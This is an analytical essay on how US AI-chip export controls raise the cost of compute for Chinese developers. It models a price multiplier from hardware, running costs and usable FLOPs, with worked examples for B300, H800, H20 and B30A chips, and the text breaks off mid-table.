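# AI chip export controls as a price wedge: how to estimate the extra cost of compute and what it delays

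## How export controls raise the price of computing power

Since October 2022 the United States has barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and it has also limited sales to some other countries. Chinese developers have continued to build AI systems by buying weaker chips that the rules allowed, buying Chinese-made chips, renting machines in foreign data centres and obtaining smuggled hardware. Most of these routes cost more for the same amount of useful calculation than an ordinary order from Nvidia, the American company that leads the market. The standard economic measure of such an obstacle is the price increase that would have the same effect on the buyer. For chips, this measure gives an estimate of what the controls cost a Chinese developer, which can then be used to estimate how much later, or at how much greater expense, the developer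 reaches a given scale.

### Chips, operations and training runs

An AI accelerator is a processor that does many simple calculations at once, which is what AI software mostly needs. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which chipmakers first developed to draw images on screens. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the first use of GPUs for training AI systems to around 2010–2012. People in the field call the calculating capacity of such chips "compute".

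The unit of calculation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts often use as a yardstick, does about 4 × 10¹⁵ (four million billion) FLOPs a second, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

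In a training run, a developer produces a working model by passing a very large amount of text, images or other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. A 2023 US executive order required developers to notify the government of runs larger than 10²⁶ operations. At full advertised speed, one H100 would need almost 800 years to complete a run of that size, and 25,000 of them would need about twelve days. Real runs take a good deal longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The operations that chips actually deliver to a training run are called usable FLOPs, and the gap between usable and advertised FLOPs affects nearly every price in the estimate.

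Frontier developers, who build the most capable models, buy chips on this scale or larger because more compute has reliably made models more capable. According to CSIS, training GPT-4 in 2023 took roughly 25,000 GPUs, and the cluster xAI built in Memphis has about 100,000. CSIS also cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could require millions by 2030. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models has doubled about every six months since the deep learning era began.

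The final training run is also only part of the bill. A developer needs chips for inference, which means running finished models for users, and for the experiments that come before any large run. Sastry and colleagues say that inference takes up most of the world's AI compute, and they cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that it makes up 90 percent of its workload. Yet OpenAI spent most of its 2024 compute on research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), another Washington think tank. These claims can both be true, since a cloud company serves many customers and OpenAI was trying to build its next model. Carnegie also argues that an advantage in chips compounds, because more chips make better products, which bring in more revenue, which pays for more research.

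For China, the Carnegie Endowment concludes, the kind of chip it can buy matters far less than the number it can amass. That claim is close to the founding assumption of a price model. If weaker chips in larger numbers can do the work of stronger ones, then compute behaves somewhat like a commodity, and it makes sense to ask what a unit costs from each supplier. Simply counting chips won't do, though. CSIS projected 14.3 million accelerators in the United States at the end of 2025 against fewer than 5 million in China, and noted that the real gap was wider because the American chips were faster. (The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which CSIS judged too hard to quantify.)

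### What the controls have done since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened the limits to catch chips designed to fall just below them, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing framework, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework, but did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026. In April 2025 Washington halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, then let them resume three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. President Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200 in December 2025, but Nvidia had stopped shipping it to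 China by November 2026. That month BIS began to require licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The controls raise the price of compute indirectly, by pushing buyers towards inferior or riskier sources. A chip that sits just under the limits may sell for less than the best one, but it delivers fewer usable FLOPs, so each FLOP can cost more. A Chinese chip may need more electricity and more engineers' time to do the same work. The owner of a foreign data centre charges a margin for remote access, and a smuggler charges for the risk of prison. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that remote access supplied about 24 percent of China's AI computing power in 2026 and smuggling about 22 percent, according to Mint's *A game-changing move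 just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

Export controls can act on price and quantity at once, as the H200 licences show. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists several licence conditions, including a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. The tariff raises the price, but a buyer with enough money can pay it. Another condition capped total shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity that went to American customers. Chinese buyers cannot get past that cap by paying more, so a model that includes only prices will misdescribe it.

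### Multiplier, wedge and elasticity

The price multiplier, m, is the denied buyer's cost per usable FLOP divided by that of a permitted buyer, who can purchase the best chips freely. The price wedge is m minus one. For example, if petrol costs $1 a litre on one side of a border and $2 on the other, and a guard stops drivers on the expensive side from crossing to fill up, those drivers face a multiplier of 2 and a wedge of 100 percent.

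The multiplier m alone does not determine how much petrol the second driver buys. A nurse who must drive to a hospital every day will buy nearly as much as before, while somebody who drives mostly for pleasure will cut back more. Economists measure this difference with the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. This definition applies to small changes, so the effect of a doubling must be compounded. If ε stays constant as the price rises, the quantity falls to m^(−ε) times its old level and the total bill changes to m^(1−ε) times its old level. For a driver who used to buy 100 litres a month for $100, a doubled price has the following effects.

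| Elasticity (ε) | Litres a month | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $200 |
| 0.5 | 71 | $141 |
| 1 | 50 | $100 |
| 1.5 | 35 | $71 |

Suppose a training run costs a permitted buyer $100 million, and a denied buyer faces twice the price for compute (m = 2). If the denied buyer's price elasticity of demand is near zero, it does the same run at the same time for $200 million, so the controls only raise its costs. If its elasticity is one, it spends the same $100 million on a run half the size, and reaches the full size only when it has raised more money or chips have become cheaper. The same price wedge can therefore make training runs smaller and later or only make them more expensive, so any estimate of the delay depends on how buyers respond to the higher price.

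The effect of a higher compute price is harder to estimate than the petrol example suggests, because a developer short of compute does not have to shrink its biggest run. It can take chips from its customers or its experiments instead, which leads to worse service or slower research. A government can likewise move chips to one laboratory from the rest of the country. CSIS argues that the key question is whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the American ones, and it judged that China already had enough to match a run on 100,000 GPUs despite its much smaller total. An elasticity for Chinese demand as a whole may therefore poorly describe the one laboratory that Beijing decides to favour.

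The gap between American and Chinese AI models is also a poor measure of what the controls do. Mint reports that researchers in both countries put American models roughly six months ahead. But that lead reflects differences in talent, capital and data as well as chips, and some of it might exist without any controls. The part that the controls cause has to be estimated from chip prices and how firms respond to them.

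### Denial or a surmountable cost

People who write about the controls disagree on what such a price rise is for, or whether that is the right description at all. One group sees the purpose as denial. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* describes a strategy that "seeks to deny powerful AI compute to strategic rivals". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) treats smuggling as a gap for the government to close, and complains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lacks the resources even to learn how large the gap is. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should therefore stay. BIS uses similar language, describing its 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military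 advantage".

The opposing group thinks China can overcome the cost, and that the cost drives it to build substitutes. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, points to widespread smuggling and to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that spent far less than its American rivals on a highly competitive model. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), goes further. It argues that cutting American firms off from the Chinese market gives Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had, and so speeds up the progress that the controls should slow. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes much the same argument.

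A price model can help with the part of this disagreement that is about numbers. ITIF reports that analysts expected Huawei's newer chips to match the H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost. A Chinese developer that could buy any quantity on those terms would face no price wedge against the H100, though it might still face one against the newer Nvidia chips that permitted buyers now use. But if such chips were freely available, it would be hard to explain why so many Chinese buyers smuggle chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's compute. The most likely explanation is that Huawei's chips are less useful than their specifications suggest, too scarce, or both. The Institute for Progress stresses the shortage. It expects Huawei's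 production to fall well short of Chinese demand even at its peak, in which case the list price would not show what additional compute costs.

The claim that controls spur substitutes is harder to settle. ITIF's figures for the Chinese government's chip investment funds rise from 139 billion yuan in 2014 to 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The latest fund fits ITIF's argument, but the first came eight years before the chip controls, so part of the drive for self-sufficiency does not depend on them. China's response to the H200 also suggests this. When Washington was willing to license the chip, China restricted its import to steer companies towards domestic processors, and about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter, as Financial Express reported. However, four years of controls may have taught Beijing not to rely on American supply, which would support ITIF's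 view, and the H200 episode does not rule this out.

If controls speed up the development of substitutes, the multiplier m is high at first and falls later, perhaps faster than it would have without controls. Any estimate of m therefore needs a date, and ITIF could be right about 2032 even if the wedge is large in 2026.

In the model, algorithmic improvements like DeepSeek's reduce the number of FLOPs that a given capability requires but don't change the price per FLOP. If a denied buyer pays twice the permitted buyer's price per FLOP (m = 2) and halves the FLOPs it needs, its bill falls to what the permitted buyer used to pay. However, algorithms are easy to share, as Sastry and colleagues stress, so the permitted buyer can usually adopt the same improvement and halve its own bill. Such gains therefore help China reach a fixed level of capability but do much less to close the gap with a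 rival that has the same algorithms and cheaper chips. Chatham House accepts that the controls appear to limit the compute available to Chinese companies.

The two camps also agree more about the purpose of the controls than their slogans suggest. CSIS, which wants the controls to succeed, says they are meant to raise barriers to entry, not to achieve a perfect embargo. One expert told The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that the goal should be to make evasion "costly, risky, and limited in scale". Cost and risk affect the price of compute, while limits on scale affect the quantity available. Those limits give believers in denial their best argument, because if China cannot get more compute at any price, the price it pays is the wrong thing to measure. A usable model has to allow for both possibilities and specify which one applies to each source of chips.

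The first step is to choose a common unit of compute, because even well-informed people compare chips in incompatible ways. ITIF called the H20 comparable to the H100 in its specifications, while the Institute for Progress rates the H200, which belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100, almost six times as powerful as the H20. The next step is to use that unit to price threshold chips (those designed to sit just under the limits), Chinese chips, rented capacity abroad and smuggled hardware. Combining those prices gives the price multiplier, unless the available quantity is capped. How strongly demand responds to price then determines how much compute the denied buyer gives up, and the result can be expressed in months of delay or extra dollars.

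## Choosing the unit: the cost of a usable FLOP

The cost of a usable FLOP is what a machine costs its owner in a year, divided by the calculations that the machine delivers in that year:

cost per usable FLOP = (yearly hardware cost + yearly power cost + yearly hosting cost) ÷ (peak FLOPs per second × share of peak achieved × seconds of productive running a year)

The yearly hardware cost is the purchase price divided by the years of service. Hosting covers the building, repairs and staff. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, a 2026 paper on training efficiency, uses the same denominator, dividing the arithmetic a model needs by the share of peak performance achieved and by the share of time spent productively.

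### A worked example: the eight-chip B300 server

The B300 was Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPU of 2025, and a standard server holds eight of them. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* cites industry sources who put the American price of such a server at about $550,000 in April 2026, up from about $500,000 late in 2025. As a rough check, the later *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) put Chinese asking prices of up to $3.4 million at five to six times the American price, which implies an American price of $570,000 to $680,000.

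The running costs below are assumptions, since hosting contracts and electricity tariffs vary widely. The eight chips can draw 8.8 kilowatts together, and the example allows 14 kilowatts for the whole machine and its cooling, at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The performance figures come from Reflection, an AI company that trained its Beam model on 6,144 chips of the same generation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an average model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 18 percent for the first training stage (pretraining), meaning the chips averaged 18 percent of their peak speed while it was running. Goodput, the share of calendar time spent on steps that the final model kept, was 77 percent.

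| Item | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, per year | $137,500 | $550,000 over four years (assumed life) |
| Electricity, per year | $10,000 | 14 kW at 8 cents (assumed) |
| Hosting, repairs and staff, per year | $49,000 | assumed |
| Total, per year | $196,500 | sum |
| Peak speed | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs a second | 8 chips × 2,250 trillion |
| Share of peak achieved | 18% | Beam |
| Productive time | 77% | Beam |
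| Usable FLOPs, per year | 7.9 × 10²² | product |
| Cost of 10¹⁸ usable FLOPs | $2.50 | total ÷ usable FLOPs |

At that price, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $250 million. If the chips ran at their advertised peak all year, the same run would cost $35 million.

Beam's numbers are probably pessimistic because they count as lost the 1.7 days of the 21.9-day run when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. Excluding those days raises goodput to about 83 percent and lowers the cost to $2.30. The cost would be about $0.90 for a run that achieved 40 percent of peak and lost only 5 percent of its time.

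### Why chips fall short of their peak

The peak speed depends on the number format. Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to multiply. The H100's advertised speed of about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, which CSIS used, is four times its 16-bit speed of 989 trillion. Halving the bits and counting a mode that skips zeros, which works only if half the numbers are zero, would account for that difference. Much training still uses 16-bit numbers. The 25,000 H100s that needed twelve days for 10²⁶ operations at full advertised speed would need 47 days at their 16-bit peak, and about four months at the speed Nvidia's engineers measured on a real model (below).

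Training formats are getting shorter. Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 Super model in a 4-bit format from start to finish, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching to 8 bits near the end brought no lasting gain in accuracy on later tasks. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that a 4-bit run can exceed 100 percent utilisation when measured against the 16-bit peak. The simplest convention is to measure every chip against its 16-bit peak and let utilisation rise above 100 percent where a shorter format allows it.

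Memory size is another limit. During training, a chip must hold the model's intermediate results until it needs them again. If they don't fit, the developer can discard them and recalculate them later. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that doing this for whole layers of the model adds about 33 percent to the arithmetic. The repeated work doesn't count as usable. Careful engineering, such as recalculating only the parts that take little computation, cuts the extra arithmetic to under 5 percent.

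Chips also lose time waiting for data from one another. The delay is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only a few of many specialist sub-networks and so must constantly pass data between the chips that hold them. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, before optimisation this traffic takes around 20 percent of training time inside a rack of 72 closely linked chips, and 40 to 60 percent when H100s exchange it between servers. When Nvidia's engineers trained the DeepSeek-V3 model, they got 368 trillion FLOPs a second from each H100 and 1,048 trillion from each GB200, a newer chip that comes in such racks. The GB200 delivered 2.8 times as much as the H100, though its 16-bit peak is only 2.5 times as high. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), scattering a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can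 also make it two to three times slower.

Software accounts for a good deal of the rest. Reflection shortened each training step by 10 percent by replacing one small routine that had been crowding out communication between chips. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week review of large internal clusters at Nvidia, which found that training runs averaged about 20 percent of peak. Nvidia's engineers consider 35 to 50 percent healthy. Developers' own figures can also be badly wrong. For one 288-GPU job in that fleet, the developer's software reported 54 percent because it miscounted the arithmetic in an unusual model design, while hardware counters showed 26 percent.

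Failures matter more as clusters grow, because ordinary training needs every chip working at once. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta later kept 95 to 97 percent of its time productive on about 32,000 GPUs. On 100,000, something failed every 18 minutes and a restart took up to 10 minutes, so only 44 percent of the time was productive. A new method that restarts only the affected group of chips raised this to 80 percent.

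| Training run | Chips | Share of 16-bit peak | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* (2025), small research models | 128 H100 | 56% | not reported |
| Beam, pretraining | 6,144 GB300 | 21% steady, 18% average | 77% (92% after fixes) |
| Beam, later stage with long documents | GB300 | 7.7% | 86% |
| Nvidia internal fleet | mixed | about 20% | not reported |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | 32,000 | not reported | 95–97% |
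| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | 98,000–100,000 | not reported | 44%, or 80% with new method |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Reflection's 7.7 percent is surely too low because it leaves out the arithmetic of attention, the step in which a model relates words to one another. Attention made up about 2 percent of the total in pretraining but must be far more with long documents. Still, 56 percent on 128 chips and about 20 percent on thousands is what one would expect if scale and mixture-of-experts designs both reduce the share of peak speed that chips achieve.

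Suppose a buyer denied strong chips needs three weak chips to replace each strong one, so that a run on 32,000 chips becomes a run on about 100,000. If Meta's failure rates carry over, productive time falls from about 96 percent to 80 percent with the best recovery method and to 44 percent with the ordinary one. Failures alone would then make each usable FLOP cost between 1.2 and 2.2 times as much.

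### From the hardware price to the multiplier

News reports usually give the price of a server, but the estimate needs the price multiplier, m. Converting one to the other takes four quantities: s, the share of the permitted buyer's yearly cost spent on hardware; h, the denied buyer's hardware price divided by the permitted buyer's; k, the same ratio for running costs; and u, the usable FLOPs from the denied buyer's machine as a fraction of those from the permitted buyer's.

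If the permitted buyer spends C a year on a machine, sC goes on hardware and (1 − s)C on power and hosting. The denied buyer pays h times the first amount and k times the second, so its yearly cost is C(s·h + (1 − s)·k). It gets u times as many usable FLOPs for the money. Dividing its cost per usable FLOP by the permitted buyer's cancels C and leaves

m = (s·h + (1 − s)·k) / u

In the B300 example, hardware accounts for $137,500 of the $196,500 total, so s is 0.7. If a denied buyer pays five times the American price for an identical server (h = 5), with the same running costs and performance (k = u = 1), then m = 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8. The wedge is 280 percent, less than the 400 percent increase in the hardware price, because the electricity and the building cost the same as before.

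Lower utilisation raises m. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for B300 systems that reach China, and if slower repairs reduce the buyer's usable FLOPs by a fifth (u = 0.8), m rises to 4.75. A chip that sells at the same price but delivers half the performance has an m of 2, even though its buyer paid no premium.

The cost of 10¹⁸ usable FLOPs ranged from $0.90 to $2.50 above, depending on how well the run went, but low utilisation that both buyers share cancels out of m. Only the difference between their utilisation rates remains, in u. Estimating m therefore requires knowing whether Chinese developers get less out of the same hardware, but not the absolute level of utilisation, which developers seldom publish.

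### Rival units

Published comparisons of chips often use Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure in the US export rules. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits in each operation. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Including the bits is meant to make number formats comparable, since a chip usually runs twice as fast when the bits are halved. Epoch AI counts smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's performance as a number of H100s.

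Unusually, the B300's TPP depends on the number format. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that it does 4,500 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion with 4-bit ones. Its TPP is therefore 36,000 at 8 or 16 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits, and the rules count the highest value. A B300 is 3.5 H100-equivalents at 4 bits, but 2.3 at 8 or 16 bits.

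Whether the B300 outranks AMD's MI355X, a rival chip from the same year, depends on the unit. The MI355X is 1.12 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, so a developer training in 16 bits would rank it first on paper. The B300 ranks first by TPP, with a score of 56,000 to the MI355X's 40,000 or so, assuming the MI355X's speed doubles as usual when the number of bits halves. At 32 bits, the B300 is seven times as fast.

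The choice of unit also affects cost comparisons. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that a dollar spent on B300s buys 2.57 times as much TPP as a dollar spent on H200s. That ratio uses the B300's 4-bit performance. At 16 bits, the same prices give a ratio of about 1.65. Using the larger figure for a developer that still trains in 16 bits would overstate the disadvantage of being confined to H200s.

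No version of TPP captures memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. The H100 and H200 have identical 16-bit speeds, but the H200 reads its memory at 4.8 terabytes a second and the H100 at 3.35, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. The difference matters little for much training work but a great deal for running finished models, because producing each word means reading much of the model from memory and doing little arithmetic on it. An estimate of delayed training runs should use usable FLOPs, measured in 16-bit arithmetic. For a company that mostly serves customers, u is better measured in words produced per second, which can give a quite different m.

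### How fast a dollar buys more compute

A buyer cut off from new chips also falls behind as the permitted buyer's chips improve, so the estimate must include the rate of improvement. Researchers have put that rate between 30 and 49 percent a year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in performance per dollar | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early study | about 32% (all GPUs), 40% (GPUs used for machine learning) | peak FLOPs a second |
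| Epoch AI, leading data-centre chips | 30% | 16-bit or 32-bit speed, with server costs |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 41% (16-bit), 31% (32-bit) | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 |
| Epoch AI, chips sold 2023–2025 | 49% (90% interval 36–66%) | TPP, weighted by spending |

Most of the disagreement between Del Sozzo's 41 percent and Epoch AI's 30 percent comes from what each group counted. Epoch AI covered about 170 devices of many kinds, while Del Sozzo and colleagues included only 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, which they regard as the chips most AI developers use. They also track a chip's total speed as one series, so their trend includes the jump in speed from 2017, when Nvidia added special circuits for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which do most AI arithmetic. Epoch AI analysed those circuits separately from the chip's ordinary ones.

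The two estimates also use different prices. Epoch AI divided the price of a whole eight-chip server by eight and adjusted for inflation. Del Sozzo and colleagues used release prices without adjustment. The lack of adjustment cannot explain why their figure is higher, because inflation raises later prices and so makes progress look slower.

Epoch AI's newer estimate of 49 percent instead measures how much performance buyers got for the money they spent. It weights each chip by its sales, prices Google's and Amazon's in-house chips near production cost, and covers only three years. Performance per dollar grew about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300. The 49 percent estimate is the best guide to what a permitted buyer gained between 2023 and 2025. For projections beyond a year or two, the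 30 to 41 percent range is safer because it covers many generations of chips.

These series mostly leave out running costs. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which draws on Epoch AI, includes only the purchase price. Including electricity would probably make the trend slightly steeper, because Del Sozzo and colleagues find that performance per watt has improved faster than performance per dollar.

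The choice of trend soon affects the estimated extra cost. Suppose a denied buyer can get only today's chips at today's prices while a permitted buyer can get newer ones. After two years, the denied buyer pays 1.7 times as much per unit of peak performance if performance per dollar grows 30 percent a year, 2.0 times at 41 percent and 2.2 times at 49 percent.

### Where the errors come from

Nobody outside the deals knows what large buyers pay, because Nvidia typically announces no retail price for its best chips and big customers negotiate in bulk. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of their GPUs, for which they had no price, from the per-dollar analysis. Epoch AI uses one representative price for most chips and warns that prices are especially uncertain in restricted markets. This uncertainty affects both the Chinese and American costs in the multiplier. If the largest American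 developers get 20 percent off the $550,000 server, a Chinese buyer paying $2.75 million faces a multiplier of 4.4, instead of 3.8 at the full American price.

Mixing purchase and rental prices causes a subtler mistake. In April 2026 a B300 server in China sold for about 7 million yuan ($1 million) and rented for as much as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, as The Standard reported. With the assumptions above, buying at that price gives m = 1.6. Renting costs about $326,000 a year. If that includes power and hosting, m is 1.7 against an American owner's costs. The two answers are close, which is reassuring, but the rental figure contains the landlord's profit and the American one does not. An American company that rents pays a landlord too, so rents should be compared with rents. (Short contracts also cost more than long ones, and scarcity shows up in them first.)

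The last big assumption is how long a chip lasts. Four years is the convention, though a chip may stop being worth running well before it breaks. With a three-year life, hardware is a larger share of total cost, so h = 5 gives m = 4.0. With a six-year life, m is 3.4. These calculations assume that both buyers replace their chips on the same schedule, which is doubtful when one has paid five times as much for them. If the permitted buyer replaces its servers after four years and the denied buyer after six, m drops to 2.6. The real saving is smaller, because older machines fail more often and take up power and space that newer ones would use better. But the denied buyer still has good reason to run old hardware for longer, so an estimate that gives both sides four years will tend to overstate the wedge.

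## Pricing chips built to fit under the limits

Nvidia made several chips for Chinese buyers by reducing one or two features of a stronger chip until it fell outside the export rules. How much these threshold chips raise the price of a usable FLOP depends on which feature Nvidia cut. Reducing the speed of the links between chips slows training far less than reducing the speed of arithmetic.

### The limits as formulas

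Under the October 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions at once:

TPP ≥ 4,800 and link speed ≥ 600 gigabytes a second

The link speed is the rate at which data can enter and leave the chip, added up over all its connections. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* gives the legal term as "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate". Because the rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, a chip of any TPP could go to China if its link speed was below 600 gigabytes a second.

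A year later BIS replaced the link-speed test with performance density, D, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Export Compliance Daily lists the new thresholds, and the table also includes the threshold BIS set in January 2026 for chips it would consider licensing.

| Date | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP ≥ 4,800 and links ≥ 600 GB/s | licence needed |
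| October 2023, paragraph a | TPP ≥ 4,800; or TPP ≥ 1,600 and D ≥ 5.92 | licence needed |
| October 2023, paragraph b | 2,400 ≤ TPP < 4,800 and 1.6 ≤ D < 5.92; or TPP ≥ 1,600 and 3.2 ≤ D < 5.92 | licence needed |
| January 2026 | TPP < 21,000 and memory bandwidth < 6,500 GB/s | case-by-case review instead of near-certain refusal |

The density test limits how much arithmetic speed Nvidia can sell to China per square millimetre of silicon. A data-centre chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 escapes control only if D is below 1.6, so it needs more than 1,500 square millimetres. The machines that print chips can expose only about 860 square millimetres at a time, and joining two pieces of that size would allow a TPP of only about 2,700. In practice, a single piece of silicon can offer a TPP of just under 2,400 at most without a licence, which takes 750 square millimetres. The H20's TPP is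 about 2,370.

### What Nvidia cut

Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to comply with the 2022 rule. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the chips' silicon as basically identical to that of the A100 and H100, with slower links and, in the H800, lower speed on 64-bit numbers. Scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, but AI training hardly uses them, so only the slower links mattered to AI developers.

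A rough calculation shows what slower links could cost. Suppose chips spend a share c of each training step waiting for data from other chips in the same server, and the cut makes those links r times slower. The step then takes 1 + c(r − 1) times as long, and the usable FLOPs fall to

u = 1 / (1 + c(r − 1))

If c is 20 percent, roughly what Nvidia's engineers saw inside a closely linked rack before optimising the traffic, halving the link speed gives u = 0.83. If better software first halves the waiting time, u is 0.91. At the same price and running costs as an H100, the multiplier m is therefore between 1.1 and 1.2. The cut did not affect traffic between servers, where H100s lose far more time, because that traffic uses separate network equipment. DeepSeek's engineers optimised their software around the H800's slow links, so their u is probably near 0.91, though the formula leaves out the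 cost of their time.

The 2023 rule closed off that workaround, so Nvidia gave the H20 only about 15 percent of the H100's peak computing speed but kept its memory fast. A separate rule limits the bandwidth of advanced memory chips, but Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that it doesn't apply to memory the maker has already packaged with a processor.

### Why a cap on each chip need not raise the price

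A developer can get the FLOPs for a training run from 10,000 chips or from 20,000 chips that are half as fast. If the slower chip also costs half as much, the total bill for chips is the same, and a cap on chip speed raises the price of compute only through the costs that grow with the number of chips, such as networking, space and some of the power.

The B30A, which Nvidia proposed for China in 2025, came close to this case. The B300 has two processor dies (pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) and eight stacks of memory. According to press reports, the B30A would have one die and four stacks, with half the performance at about half the price. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), estimates the cost of a B30A cluster that matches a B300 cluster in peak speed and memory bandwidth.

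IFP starts from card prices of about $53,000 for the B300 and $22,500 for the B30A. It has no server prices for the B30A, so it borrows them from an earlier pair of chips. An eight-chip H200 server costs about 10 times as much as one H200 card, and an H20 server about 13 times as much as an H20 card, because the rest of the machine costs much the same in either case. Those multiples give $530,000 for a B300 server and $293,000 for a B30A server. Two B30A servers therefore cost 1.1 times as much as the B300 server they replace. They need twice the networking but only 0.8 times the energy. In a B300 cluster, servers account for 71 percent of the cost, networking for 19 percent and energy for 10 percent, so

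m = 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24

IFP concludes that a Chinese developer would spend about 20 percent more than an American one, and that state subsidies could easily cover the difference.

Even 20 percent may be too high, going by IFP's own prices. An H20 server costs about $58,000 more than its eight cards, and an H200 server about $70,000 more, so the other parts seem to cost a roughly fixed sum rather than a multiple of the card price. If a B300 server and a B30A server each need about $65,000 of other parts, two B30A servers cost the same as one B300 server, and m drops to 1.17. IFP's assumption that networking costs rise in proportion to the number of chips is also questionable, because a chip that works half as fast also sends data half as fast and could use a cheaper connection. If networking costs were proportional to the work done instead, m would be 1.05 with IFP's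 server prices and almost exactly 1 with the lower ones.

Two considerations, however, would raise the estimated cost of compute from the B30A cluster. IFP assumes that both clusters achieve the same share of their peak, but the B30A cluster has twice as many chips that could fail. (Each has half the silicon and half the memory, so failures might not double.) The more important consideration is the price. Half the price was what the press expected Nvidia to charge, but Nvidia never sold a B30A in China. Export controls that raise a buyer's other costs also let the one legal seller charge more. Chinese buyers' alternatives were so much worse that Nvidia could have charged a good deal more and still found customers.

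The density test is harder to get around by using more chips. The H20 uses the same large Hopper die as the H100, so it needs as much silicon but does a fraction of the arithmetic. Cutting the price in proportion to the speed would have reduced Nvidia's profit. In 2025 an H20 card sold for $10,000 to $13,000 and an H200 for $40,000 to $55,000, so a Chinese buyer paid about a quarter of the H200's price for 15 percent of its speed.

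### The multiplier, chip by chip

We can also price the other chips using IFP's cost shares and the formula m = (s·h + (1 − s)·k) / u. The single-server example in the last section left out the network between servers, which matters a good deal when a buyer needs many weak chips. Here hardware includes that network, so s is 0.9. Energy makes up the remaining tenth, since this estimate leaves out buildings and staff.

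The table uses server prices of about $150,000 for the H20 (a Chinese brokerage's estimate, cited by IFP), $450,000 for the H200 (the middle of IFP's range) and $550,000 for the B300. The B30A row uses IFP's 55 percent. The running-cost ratio k comes from each server's power draw: 4.2 kilowatts for the H20, 10.2 for the H200 and an assumed 14 for the B300. For u, the table compares peak speeds with 16-bit numbers and assumes that both buyers achieve the same share of peak. The H800 row instead uses the u calculated above.

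| Chip | Compared with | h | k | u | m | m if networking cost follows speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | H100 | 1 | 1 | 0.83–0.91 | 1.1–1.2 | 1.1–1.2 |
| H20 | H200 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
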